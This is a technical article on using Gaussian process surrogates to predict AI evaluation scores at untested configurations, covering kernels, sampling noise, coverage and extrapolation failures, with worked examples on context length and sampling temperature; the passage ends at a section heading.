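# Gaussian process surrogates for AI evaluations: how far their uncertainty estimates can be trusted off-grid

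## How a Gaussian process predicts the score of an evaluation that was not run

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks and produces a score, such as the share of correct answers. The score depends on the model and on settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), the wording of the prompt, and the context length (how much text the model has to read). A configuration is one model with one value for each setting, and a grid contains every combination of the chosen models and values. The numbers of choices multiply, so five temperatures, eight prompts, four context lengths and three models make 480 configurations, which take 96,000 model calls at 200 questions each.

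An evaluator who cannot run all 480 configurations can run some of them, say 60, and predict the other 420 with a surrogate, a statistical model that takes much less compute than the runs it replaces (statisticians also call it an emulator). Gaussian process (GP) regression is a common choice because it attaches a standard deviation to every prediction. The standard deviation is only useful if it matches the surrogate's actual errors, which the evaluator has not seen for the 420 configurations that were not run.

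The savings matter most for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $320,000 with each run done eight times, and lists costs between $7.80 and $2,829 for one agent's pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. At those prices, a grid of 480 configurations on GAIA would cost between about $3,700 and $1.36 million. Evaluators can also save money by asking fewer questions at each configuration. According to Hugging Face, this can reduce computing by 100 to 200 times on static question sets while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the comparable reduction for agents is only 2 to 3.5 times. The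 other way to save is to skip whole configurations.

The method comes from mining. Danie Krige estimated gold grades across the Witwatersrand reef in South Africa from samples at a few boreholes, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron built a general theory on his work around 1960. Geostatisticians still call the method kriging. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) reviewed and demonstrated its use on slow simulation codes. It modelled a code's output as one realisation of a random process, which gave a fast predictor with estimates of its uncertainty. *Historical Perspective*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, describes the fitted GP as the canonical surrogate today. Unlike a deterministic simulation code, a language model usually does not return the same output every time, so an evaluation is a computer experiment with noise.

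### Turning settings into inputs

A GP needs a measure of how similar two configurations are. Temperature is a number that can be used directly, but for context length the logarithm is often a better input. Evaluators tend to double context length, and on a log scale 8,000 and 16,000 tokens are as far apart as 32,000 and 64,000.

Models and prompts are categories with no natural order. The simplest encoding gives each category its own input, equal to 1 for that category and 0 otherwise. Any two different models are then the same distance apart, so a single correlation applies to every pair. A more flexible approach estimates a separate correlation for each pair. This requires three correlations for three models but 28 for eight prompts, which is a lot to estimate from 60 runs. An evaluator can also replace each prompt with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning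 close together, so that even a new prompt has a position.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt its own unknown pass rate and update that rate only with runs on that prompt, so the estimate for a prompt with no runs stays at its prior. They note that a GP over an embedding space could link the prompts, but would need more computing and additional assumptions about how prompts depend on each other. Without such assumptions, a GP could not predict the score of an untested configuration.

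### The prior mean and the kernel

In the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly normal. Here, each configuration x has one variable, f(x), which is its true score. This is the score an evaluator would measure without sampling noise, if the number of questions were unlimited. Two functions specify the process. The prior mean is the best guess of the score before any run, and is often a constant m₀. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the true scores at x and x′.

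The most widely used kernel is the squared exponential. For a single numeric setting, with d the distance between two values, it is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² is the variance of the score before any data. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two values can be before their scores become nearly unrelated. Functions drawn from this process are extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order, and Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, another chapter of the book, report the statistician Michael Stein's objection that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes. Stein recommended the Matérn family, whose two most common members are

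Matérn 3/2: k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)

Matérn 5/2: k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

The functions are once differentiable in the 3/2 case and twice in the 5/2 case. Dividing each kernel by s² gives a correlation:

| Distance between two values | Squared exponential | Matérn 5/2 | Matérn 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| half a length-scale | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
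| 2 length-scales | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The kernels differ most at short distances, where the squared exponential makes a run more informative about its close neighbours. All three are stationary, so the covariance depends only on the difference between two configurations. They therefore assume that changing the temperature from 0 to 0.3 matters about as much as changing it from 0.7 to 1.0. If a model's accuracy is flat up to some context length and then drops sharply, no single length-scale describes it well. Rasmussen and Williams also describe non-stationary kernels, in which the length-scale varies across the input space, but the evaluator then has to estimate more from the same runs.

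With several settings, the usual construction multiplies one correlation per setting:

k(x, x′) = s² × ρ(temperature) × ρ(context length) × ρ(prompt) × ρ(model)

Rasmussen and Williams show that the product of valid kernels over different input spaces is also a valid kernel, so one Gaussian process can handle both numeric and categorical settings. Under a product kernel, the scores of two configurations are strongly correlated only if the configurations are close in every setting. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 for each of four settings, the overall correlation is only 0.41. A sum of kernels is also valid, but it makes the much stronger assumption that the settings act separately, so a model that is ten points better than another at one temperature is ten points better at every temperature. An evaluator who makes this assumption can learn from far fewer runs, but will be wrong wherever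 prompts and models interact.

Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel "determines almost all the generalization properties of a GP model", and says this is why the software packages GPML and GPy deliberately have no default kernel.

### Sampling noise and scores between 0 and 1

A run returns the true score plus noise. For questions with right or wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), so the noise variance is p(1 − p)/n. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%, so the noise variance changes across the grid. In an evaluation, the analyst can calculate this variance approximately from the formula, but in many applications it has to be learned from the data. Gramacy's chapter *Heteroskedasticity*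 surveys ways to learn it.

The approximation fails when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error 3.05 times as large as the simple formula gives. A surrogate that used the simple formula would treat those scores as much more precise than they are and would fit noise.

Reusing the same questions creates a different problem, because the standard GP assumes that the noise in different runs is independent. The variance p(1 − p)/n comes partly from which questions the test includes and partly from which answers the model samples. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the total variance per question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the answers. If all 480 configurations use the same 200 questions,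 they share much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions. It is cleaner to define the true score as the expected score on those 200 questions. Then only the sampling of answers counts as noise, and its standard deviation in this example is 2.9 points instead of 3.5. Temperature, one of the settings on the grid, complicates this further, because at temperature 0 the sampled answer no longer varies and this noise vanishes.

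A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so a prediction of 97% with a standard deviation of 3 points has a 95% interval that extends to 103%. Analysts commonly avoid this by modelling the logit of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which ranges from minus to plus infinity as the score p goes from 0 to 1. On the logit scale, the noise variance is approximately 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions, so scores close to 0 or 1 are the noisiest. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so analysts usually add half a correct and half an incorrect answer before computing it. Converting an interval back to percentages leaves its coverage unchanged, because the logit preserves order.

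### The posterior mean and variance

Suppose the evaluator has run n configurations and holds their scores in a vector y. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the runs and N the diagonal matrix of their noise variances. For an untested configuration z, let c be the vector of kernel values between z and each run. Under the prior, y and f(z) are jointly normal: y has covariance K + N, f(z) has variance s², and the covariance between them is c. The standard formula for conditioning one part of a normal vector on another then gives a normal distribution for f(z) with

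mean: m(z) = m₀ + cᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − m₀)

variance: v(z) = s² − cᵀ(K + N)⁻¹c

The posterior mean m(z) for an evaluation z that was not run is the prior guess plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed scores and that guess. The posterior variance v(z) is the signal variance minus the reduction due to the completed runs. Its square root is the posterior standard deviation, and the 95% interval is m(z) ± 1.96√v(z).

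With a single run, the formulas reduce to ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the prior mean is 70%, the signal standard deviation is 8 points, and the correlation between z and the run is 0.6. The run scores 80% on 200 questions, with a noise variance of 8 squared points. That score is 10 points above the prior mean, and the difference gets a weight of 0.6 × 64/(64 + 8) = 0.53, so the prediction for z is 75.3%. The variance falls from 64 to 64 × (1 − 0.36 × 64/72) = 43.5, so the standard deviation falls from 8 points to 6.6.

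The standard deviation of 6.6 describes uncertainty about the true score at z. A new 200-question run there would add its own noise, so the standard deviation for its result is about 7.3. In a check against held-out runs, intervals for the true score will therefore miss the noisy measured scores too often, even if the surrogate is perfect.

These calculations take little compute, even on a laptop. Rasmussen and Williams put the main step at n³/6 operations, which is about 18 million for all 480 configurations.

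### Fitting the kernel

Nobody knows the length-scales or the signal variance in advance, and evaluators normally choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP assigned to the observed scores before seeing them:

log p(y) = −½(y − m₀)ᵀ(K + N)⁻¹(y − m₀) − ½ log|K + N| − (n/2) log 2π

In the lecture *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, Rasmussen (2022) interprets the log marginal likelihood as a data-fit term plus a complexity penalty. A very short length-scale lets the curve pass almost exactly through every observation, but it also spreads the prior over a huge variety of wiggly functions, and the penalty outweighs the better fit.

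Rasmussen and Williams demonstrate the trade-off on artificial data from a GP with a length-scale of 1, a signal standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When they fixed the length-scale at 0.3 and refitted the other two parameters, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, the curve swung sharply to pass through two neighbouring points, and the error bars widened quickly away from the data. When they fixed it at 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89 and the curve became nearly flat. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct values than for either alternative. The same observations can therefore produce very different error bars, depending on a few fitted numbers. In the 480-configuration example there might be six: two length-scales, one correlation between prompts, one between models, the signal variance and the prior mean.

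The formulas for m(z) and v(z) then use those six numbers as if they were known exactly. A fully Bayesian analysis averages over their plausible values and generally gives somewhat wider intervals, but plugging in the fitted values is common. With few runs, or with runs bunched in one part of the grid, the fitted values can be far off, and v(z) does not account for this error.

### The posterior variance does not depend on the scores

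The vector y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so with the kernel and the noise variances fixed, v(z) depends only on where the runs were. In the single-run example, a score of 60% instead of 80% would have moved the prediction from 75.3% to 64.7% but, for the same noise variance, left the standard deviation at 6.6 points. Rasmussen and Williams point out that this is a general property of the normal distribution, and Gramacy makes the same point in the chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* about the amount by which data reduce the variance.

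Before paying for a set of runs, an evaluator can compute the variance that would remain after them. Methods that choose the next run by its expected effect on uncertainty use this calculation.

The error bars also don't widen just because the scores are surprising. Suppose two evaluations use the same 60 configurations, kernel and noise variances, but the scores drift gently in one and jump by 30 points between neighbouring prompts in the other. The error bars at the 420 untested configurations are identical. In practice, the scores affect the error bars through the noise formula, which uses p, and through fitting, since jumpy scores lead to a shorter length-scale or a larger signal variance. But a fitted length-scale applies to the entire grid. If one model's scores are erratic at one context length and everything else is smooth, the fitted length-scale of a stationary kernel is a compromise,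 and the error bars are too narrow near the erratic scores and too wide elsewhere.

### Far from every run the variance stops at the signal variance

Because K + N is positive definite, the variance formula never subtracts a negative quantity, so v(z) cannot exceed s². With the stationary kernels described above, every entry of c approaches zero as z moves away from all the runs, so the prediction approaches m₀ and the variance approaches s².

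A Gaussian process's posterior standard deviation quickly returns to its prior value, s, as configurations move away from the data. After a single noise-free run, the posterior standard deviation under the squared exponential kernel is s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation with that run. This is 80% of s at one length-scale from the run and 99% at two. At three, it differs from s by less than one part in ten thousand. Beyond that distance, the surrogate gives nearly the same interval no matter how far the configuration is from the tested range. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, the error bars keep growing as the inputs move away from the data. Gramacy considers it an advantage of GPs that their extrapolations, though not trustworthy, are at least predictable.

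The interval far from the data can be too narrow because the evaluator estimates s² from the tested configurations. Suppose those scored between 67% and 83%, and the fit gave a mean of 75% and a signal standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% interval far from the data is then about 67% to 83%, roughly the range already seen. If the model's accuracy falls to 30% at an untested context length, the true score is more than 11 standard deviations from the prediction. Nothing in the formulas would have widened the interval before the evaluator tested that length.

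The ceiling holds exactly only when the prior mean is known. If the evaluator estimates the mean from the same runs, the variance gains an extra term, given in the documentation of OpenTURNS, a library for uncertainty analysis. For a constant mean and a configuration far from all n runs, the formula gives a variance of s²(1 + 1/n) if the runs are uncorrelated with each other. With ten such runs, this raises the ceiling on the standard deviation by about 5%. If the mean has an estimated slope, the extra term grows with the square of the distance from the runs, and the intervals widen without limit, as in linear regression. These intervals are only as reliable as the assumption that the trend is a straight line.

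### Coverage, calibration and the design measure

Coverage is the share of true scores that fall inside the stated intervals, and 95% intervals should have a coverage of 95%. The share has to be a share of something. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, make this explicit with a design measure μ, the distribution from which the evaluator draws the configurations to run. Keep the fitted surrogate as it is, draw a new configuration X from μ, and check whether f(X) lies inside the interval at X. Coverage is the probability that it does:

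coverage = μ({x : f(x) lies in the interval at x})

In this definition, f is fixed and only the choice of configuration is random. If the evaluator picks uniformly from the 480 configurations, coverage is the fraction of them whose true scores lie inside their intervals.

Coverage is not a useful notion for a single prediction, because the true score at one configuration is a single number that is either in the interval or not. That score also can't refute the surrogate, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values, however remote. Pion and Vazquez give this as their reason for working with populations. An evaluator can estimate how often the intervals contain the true score on fresh configurations drawn from μ, and reject the surrogate if that frequency is wrong.

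A surrogate is calibrated over μ if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level, including 50% and 80% intervals as well as 95%. One way to check this is to compute, for each held-out configuration, the probability the surrogate gave to scores below the true one. If the surrogate is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, the intervals are too narrow, and if they bunch in the middle, the intervals are too wide.

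Calibration over a population does not guarantee calibration over a subset of it. Suppose the intervals cover 456 of the 480 true scores, or 95%, and all 24 misses involve one model at the longest context length. If there are 40 such configurations, coverage among them is only 40%. The 95% figure is then of little use to someone who plans to deploy that model on long documents. Conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, has the same limitation because its basic guarantee is also an average over the population that supplied the data.

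Estimating coverage takes many runs. With 40 independent held-out configurations and a true coverage of 95%, the estimate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so 40 configurations are barely enough to distinguish 95% from 90%. Configurations already in the fit can't be used instead. Pion and Vazquez show that when observations are exact, the interval at a fitted point shrinks to the observed value, so coverage there is 100% at every nominal level, however the surrogate performs elsewhere. Leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others avoids this problem, but it reuses the same data in every prediction, which introduces other biases.

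### Between the runs, beyond them, and off the list

How far an evaluator can trust the model's uncertainty intervals depends on where the new configuration lies relative to the configurations already evaluated, and four cases need to be considered separately.

The mildest case is prediction between tested values. It covers untested combinations on the grid and off-grid values, such as a temperature of 0.5 when the runs used 0.4 and 0.6. The new point has runs on both sides, and its covariances with them (the entries of c) are large, so the accuracy of the prediction depends mainly on whether the kernel's smoothness is about right. The evaluator can test these predictions directly by holding out runs at random from the same population.

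Prediction beyond the tested range is harder. For example, the longest context in the runs might be 64,000 tokens when we want the score at 256,000. The surrogate then relies on its prior mean and signal variance, which both describe the range already tested. A fair test of such predictions is to hold out one entire end of the range and predict its scores from the remaining runs. Holding out random runs does not test them, because each held-out run still has neighbours around it.

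A new category, such as a fourth model, has no position between or beyond the ones already tested. To predict its score, the evaluator has to estimate its correlation with the first three models from how those three resemble each other. Any estimate of coverage over models therefore rests on a sample of three, however many thousands of questions each one answered. The problem is worse for a setting that never varied. If every run used the same scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its steps, the scaffold contributes a correlation of exactly 1 to every pair of runs. The matrix K is then the same for any length-scale on the scaffold, so the marginal likelihood is flat and the data contain no information about how much the scaffold matters. Most evaluators would not list a constant among the inputs, so the surrogate would give the same prediction and interval for every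 scaffold, which amounts to assuming that the scaffold has no effect.

In the remaining case, someone selects the configuration because of its score, as an attacker does when searching for a prompt that makes a model misbehave. The attacker's choices are not drawn from the design measure. Even perfect 95% intervals miss 24 of the 480 true scores, and if an attacker can find those 24 and picks only from them, the intervals contain none of the scores picked. The largest error also grows with the number of configurations searched. If the standardised errors were independent and exactly normal, the largest one in the attacker's favour would typically be about three standard deviations among 480 configurations and nearly five among a million prompts.

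## One setting: a worked example and a study of sampling temperature

A surrogate for a single setting is small enough to work out by hand. In this invented example, an evaluator measures one model's accuracy at three context lengths and gets 91% at 8,000 tokens, 88% at 16,000 and 85% at 32,000. The evaluator wants to predict accuracy at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, both beyond the tested range.

The input is the number of doublings from 8,000 tokens, so the runs are at 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions are at 3 and 4. The kernel is squared exponential with a length-scale of one doubling. The prior mean (88%) and signal standard deviation (3 points) are those of the three scores. The noise standard deviation is 2 points, about the standard error of a score of 88% on 264 questions.

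### The arithmetic

The signal variance is 3² = 9 squared points, so the true scores at two lengths d doublings apart have a covariance of 9 exp(−d²/2). This is 5.46 for one doubling, 1.22 for two, 0.10 for three and 0.003 for four. Adding the noise variance of 2² = 4 to the diagonal gives the matrix K + N, with rows (13.00, 5.46, 1.22), (5.46, 13.00, 5.46) and (1.22, 5.46, 13.00).

The scores differ from the prior mean by +3, 0 and −3 points. Multiplying K + N by (1, 0, −1) gives 11.78 × (1, 0, −1), so for these scores applying the inverse only means dividing by 11.78:

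(K + N)⁻¹(y − m₀) = (0.255, 0, −0.255)

Each prediction is the prior mean plus the product of this vector with c, the covariances between the new length and the three runs:

64,000 tokens: 88 + 0.255 × 0.10 + 0 × 1.22 − 0.255 × 5.46 = 86.6%

128,000 tokens: 88 + 0.255 × 0.003 + 0 × 0.10 − 0.255 × 1.22 = 87.7%

The variances need (K + N)⁻¹c, which is (0.008, −0.104, 0.463) for 64,000 tokens and (0.007, −0.042, 0.111) for 128,000. Multiplying by c and subtracting from the signal variance gives

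64,000 tokens: 9 − (0.10 × 0.008 − 1.22 × 0.104 + 5.46 × 0.463) = 9 − 2.40 = 6.60

128,000 tokens: 9 − (0.003 × 0.007 − 0.10 × 0.042 + 1.22 × 0.111) = 9 − 0.13 = 8.87

The standard deviations are the square roots, 2.6 and 3.0 points.

### The prediction returns to the prior mean

Measured accuracy falls by 3 points each time the length doubles, yet the surrogate predicts higher accuracy at 128,000 tokens than at 64,000. The predicted curve reaches its lowest point, 86.0%, at about 37,000 tokens, just past the last run, and then climbs back towards 88%. The kernel causes this because it does not represent a continuing decline and makes the low score at 32,000 tokens informative only about nearby lengths. The correlation falls to 0.14 between lengths two doublings apart.

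*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021), a work of nuclear physics, shows the same return to the prior mean in a Gaussian process fitted to fifteen noisy points from a function that combines a straight line and a wave. Robust extrapolation would require either a non-zero mean function or a kernel with longer-range correlations.

Some researchers regard the return to the prior as a safety feature. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) adds a GP to each leaf of a decision tree so that, outside the training data, predictions move towards the prior mean and their variance rises to the prior variance. The stated aim is to avoid the overconfidence of a straight line with no error bars. This works only if the prior variance is large enough. In the context-length example, the 95% interval at 128,000 tokens runs from 82% to 94%. If the true accuracy there were 60%,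 it would be about nine standard deviations below the prediction, and the surrogate assigns a probability below 10⁻²⁰ to an accuracy that low.

### The same runs with a linear trend

The evaluator could instead model accuracy as a straight line in the number of doublings plus smooth deviations with the same kernel as before, and estimate the line from the runs. The three scores lie exactly on a line that falls by 3 points per doubling, so the surrogate predicts 82% at 64,000 tokens and 79% at 128,000. The table compares the two versions, with standard deviations in percentage points. The intervals for the linear trend include uncertainty about the line's height and slope.

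| Context length | Constant mean of 88% | 95% interval | Linear trend | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (run: 85%) | 86.0%, SD 1.6 | 83% to 89% | 85.0%, SD 1.9 | 81% to 89% |
| 64,000 | 86.6%, SD 2.6 | 82% to 92% | 82.0%, SD 4.8 | 73% to 91% |
| 128,000 | 87.7%, SD 3.0 | 82% to 94% | 79.0%, SD 8.0 | 63% to 95% |
| 256,000 | 88.0%, SD 3.0 | 82% to 94% | 76.0%, SD 10.5 | 55% to 97% |

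The two versions' predictions differ by one point at 32,000 tokens and by nearly nine at 128,000. A true accuracy of 60% at 128,000 tokens would still fall outside the linear version's interval, but by 2.4 standard deviations instead of nine. Most of that drop comes from treating the slope as uncertain. If the evaluator treated the line as known, the standard deviation at 128,000 tokens would be 3.0 points again and the interval would be 73% to 85%.

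The three runs can't show which version is right. Under this kernel and noise, the estimated slope is −3 points per doubling, with a standard error of 2.4. The error is that large because sampling noise or an ordinary smooth bend in the curve could each produce a fall of this size. The scores are only 2.1 times as probable under the best-fitting line as under the constant mean, and part of that advantage arises because the slope was fitted to those same scores. A fairer comparison sets a prior on the slope beforehand. With a normal prior that has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3 points per doubling, the two versions assign almost exactly the same probability density to the scores. The evaluator therefore has to choose between 88% and 79% using knowledge about how models behave with long inputs.

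More runs inside the tested range may not settle the choice either. Rossi (1989), in *Simplifying The Practice Of Kriging In Presence Of Trends*, estimated the thickness of a coal seam that thickens towards the north-west. Within the sampled area, kriging with a trend was no more accurate than kriging without one, so Rossi recommended the simpler method there and found a trend useful only beyond the range of influence of the data. Octave Forge's software demonstration *Ordinary kriging VS kriging with a linear trend* fits both versions to one dataset and also shows a clear difference in extrapolation.

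### Measured accuracy at long context

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, February 2026) happens to use the same doublings. It gave agents 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. It kept the tasks the same but varied how much text the agents would have to read to see all the relevant information. Each task had five random versions, giving 75 samples at each length.

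| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 96.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Medium | 72.0% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% |

Claude's first three scores also average 88%. They vary more than the invented ones, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and 75 samples give a noise standard deviation of about 3.8 points. A constant-mean GP with those values and a length-scale of one doubling would predict 87.8% at 128K, with a 95% interval from 74% to just over 100%. The measured score was 34.0%, with a standard error of about 5.5 points by the simple formula, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

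A straight line does better, but still fails for Claude. Fitted by least squares to the first three scores, it predicts 70% at 128K, which is 36 points too high. Claude lost 12 points over the first two doublings and 50 over the next two, and no line through the early scores could have shown that acceleration. For GPT-5.2 the same method predicts 49.6%, against a measured 38.7%. (The average that the benchmark's table prints for Claude over all seven lengths, 68.1%, does not match the individual scores, which average 60.5%.)

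Models also differ widely in how they respond to length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at both 32K and 128K tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, while Llama 3.2 1B gained 3.8. In the invented example, the linear trend predicts a loss of 6 points from the last measured score between the same two lengths, and the constant mean predicts a gain of almost 3. A constant mean would have predicted a change in the wrong direction for nearly every model in this study.

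A flat trend could be close to right for some newer models. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a retrieval test on which Astra scored 100.0% with 256K to 512K tokens of context and 96.3% with 512K to 1M. On the same test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.5% to 73.8%. Retrieval is an easier use of long context than the agent tasks in LOCA-bench, so these scores don't imply that Astra's performance would stay flat there too. Evaluators could be too pessimistic about a new model if they choose a trend from older models' results, or too optimistic about agent tasks if they choose it from retrieval tests.

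### GPT-5.2 over temperatures from 0 to 2

Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (July 2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, applied GP regression to the sampling temperature of GPT-5.2. They wanted to find the temperature at which the model agreed best with human assessors on whether a drug had caused the adverse event described in a report to the US Food and Drug Administration. The assessors had judged 723 such reports with the Naranjo algorithm, a ten-item questionnaire whose total score classifies a case as definite, probable, possible or doubtful.

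They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a surrogate to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run. Their rule chose the temperature with the highest probability of improvement:

PoI(T) = Φ((m(T) − best − ε) / √v(T))

Here m(T) and v(T) are the posterior mean and variance at temperature T, "best" is the highest score so far, ε is a small margin and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The posterior standard deviation helps determine which temperature the search tries next, so a wrong error bar can waste runs as well as mislead a reader.

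The surrogate had a constant prior mean and a Matérn 5/2 kernel. Heckmann and colleagues fixed its parameters by hand instead of estimating them, with a length-scale between 0.10 and 0.20 and a noise standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the search, they ran 100 cases at each of ten evenly spaced temperatures, 0.22 apart. Neighbouring temperatures on this grid have a correlation of 0.46 with a length-scale of 0.20, but only 0.10 with a length-scale of 0.10. At the shorter length-scale, the posterior standard deviation halfway between two grid temperatures would be about 78% of its prior value even if the runs had no noise.

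Performance was almost flat across the ten temperatures. The first measure of agreement, which counts matching answers and gives more weight to questions where the assessors' answers varied, averaged between 0.648 and 0.695 at each temperature, with no trend. A flat curve suggests a much longer length-scale than 0.20, or a very small signal variance, so the hand-fixed kernel probably made the error bars between the tested temperatures too wide. The study reports no coverage check to confirm this. A short length-scale is defensible for someone who fears an abrupt change and can do the extra runs, but here fitting the kernel by marginal likelihood would probably have given a smoother curve.

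In one experiment without the initial grid, the search placed 45 cases near temperature 0, 50 near temperature 2 and only 5 in between. The researchers attribute this to the probability-of-improvement rule, which explores the ends of the range first when the surrogate is flat. A reader who saw only the chosen temperatures might have mistaken the two clusters for two optimal settings.

The same experiment raised agreement on the final category from 45.0% to 72.0% of the 100 cases. Heckmann and colleagues attribute the gain to case-specific optimal temperatures, which is possible, but the evidence is weak. The search was guided by a score that compares the model's answers with the assessors', and the 72.0% comes from the same cases and assessors. If the search can try a case more than once, it can pick out answers that matched by luck. Nobody could choose a temperature this way for a new report,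 because the assessors' answers would not exist yet. Cases held out from the search would show how much of the gain carries over.

The flat curve also applies only to GPT-5.2 without reasoning, because the model accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise tells developers to remove temperature unless the effort is "none". The strongest newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't offer that option, so their temperature can't be set.

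The outputs of other models change sharply with temperature. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) used 185,600 outputs from open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and found that the accuracy of some models collapsed between temperatures 1.0 and 1.3. It tested no temperatures between those two, so it could not show where the collapse began. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulated shoppers' choices with a language model and found that responses became erratic and nonsensical above 1.8. An evaluator who had tested such models only at lower temperatures might have had no warning of the change.

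### A standard deviation entered as a variance

Some GP software expects the noise as a standard deviation, and some expects a variance. BoTorch and GPyTorch, the libraries used in the temperature study, expect a variance. Heckmann and colleagues warn that they would treat a noise value of 0.35 entered directly as a variance, giving a standard deviation of √0.35 ≈ 0.59, which smooths the surrogate too much. A simple check would catch that value, because a score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

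The paper states that 0.35 "was therefore not used", but it also describes repeating the optimisation with a "corrected GP parameterization", so the first round's noise value is unclear. The repeat used the squared noise standard deviation and a margin ε of 0.02, compared with 0.3 in an earlier version. It also used a different measure of agreement, which multiplies how close the model's answers are to the assessors' by how similar their written reasoning is.

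The new measure was also nearly flat, with averages between 0.541 and 0.564 across the ten temperatures and a standard error of about 0.017 on each. This is good evidence that temperature matters little on average for this task, but it isn't evidence about the surrogate, because the averages are computed directly from the model's answers and don't depend on the noise setting. Returning to the prior mean is harmless when the averages are this flat. If the grid had stopped at temperature 1.78, a constant mean estimated from the first nine averages would have predicted 0.551 at temperature 2.0, where the measured value was 0.555.

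Agreement on the final category fell from 72.0% to 64.0% in the repeat. A search method that uses no GP reached 61.0% with the new measure. The researchers changed the measure along with the noise and the margin, so the 8-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of the noise correction. In another experiment, which evaluated 25 cases repeatedly, agreement fell as temperature rose, with a coefficient of −0.279. The paper calls this effect small, but if the coefficient is per unit of temperature, agreement would fall by more than half its scale between temperatures 0 and 2, which would be hard to reconcile with the flat averages.

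In the context-length example, the noise standard deviation is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the correct variance is 0.0004. Suppose the evaluator enters 0.02 as the variance. The noise standard deviation becomes √0.02 ≈ 0.14, or 14 points instead of 2, so the surrogate gives the runs almost no weight. At 32,000 tokens, where the evaluator measured 85%, the prediction moves from 86.0% to 87.9%, and its standard deviation grows from 1.6 points to 2.9. The 95% interval widens from 83–89% to 82–94%. At 128,000 tokens the interval hardly changes, because the runs already had little influence there.

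The mistake can also make intervals too narrow. If the software expects a standard deviation and the evaluator enters the variance, 0.0004, the noise standard deviation is set to 0.04 points. The interval at 32,000 tokens is then 84.9% to 85.1%, although the run has a standard error of 2 points. The direction of the error also depends on the units. If an evaluator working in percentage points enters a standard deviation of 2 where the software expects a variance, the noise standard deviation becomes 1.4, which is too small, whereas the same mistake on the scale from 0 to 1 made it seven times too large.

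A noise value entered in the right form can still be too small. For experiments across cases, Heckmann and colleagues set the noise standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.08. In their repeated grid, the scores of individual cases at a single temperature had a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.18. If the surrogate received these scores one case at a time, as the paper's count of 1,000 observations suggests, the assumed noise understated the variation between cases by a factor of two to three and a half. With 100 cases at a temperature, an assumed noise of 0.08 implies a standard error of 0.008 for the average, but the measured standard error was 0.017. The evaluator can find this error without new runs by comparing the assumed noise with the spread of repeated results at one setting.

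## Standard test functions: coverage within the sampled range, and its repair

Measuring coverage takes more runs than most evaluators can pay for. Statisticians therefore test surrogates on standard mathematical formulas that stand in for an expensive computation. They fit the surrogate to the formula's values at a few dozen or a few hundred points, then compare its intervals with the true values at thousands more. The test points usually come from the same distribution as the fitted points, so these experiments involve little or no extrapolation.

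### The Goldstein-Price function with 150 runs

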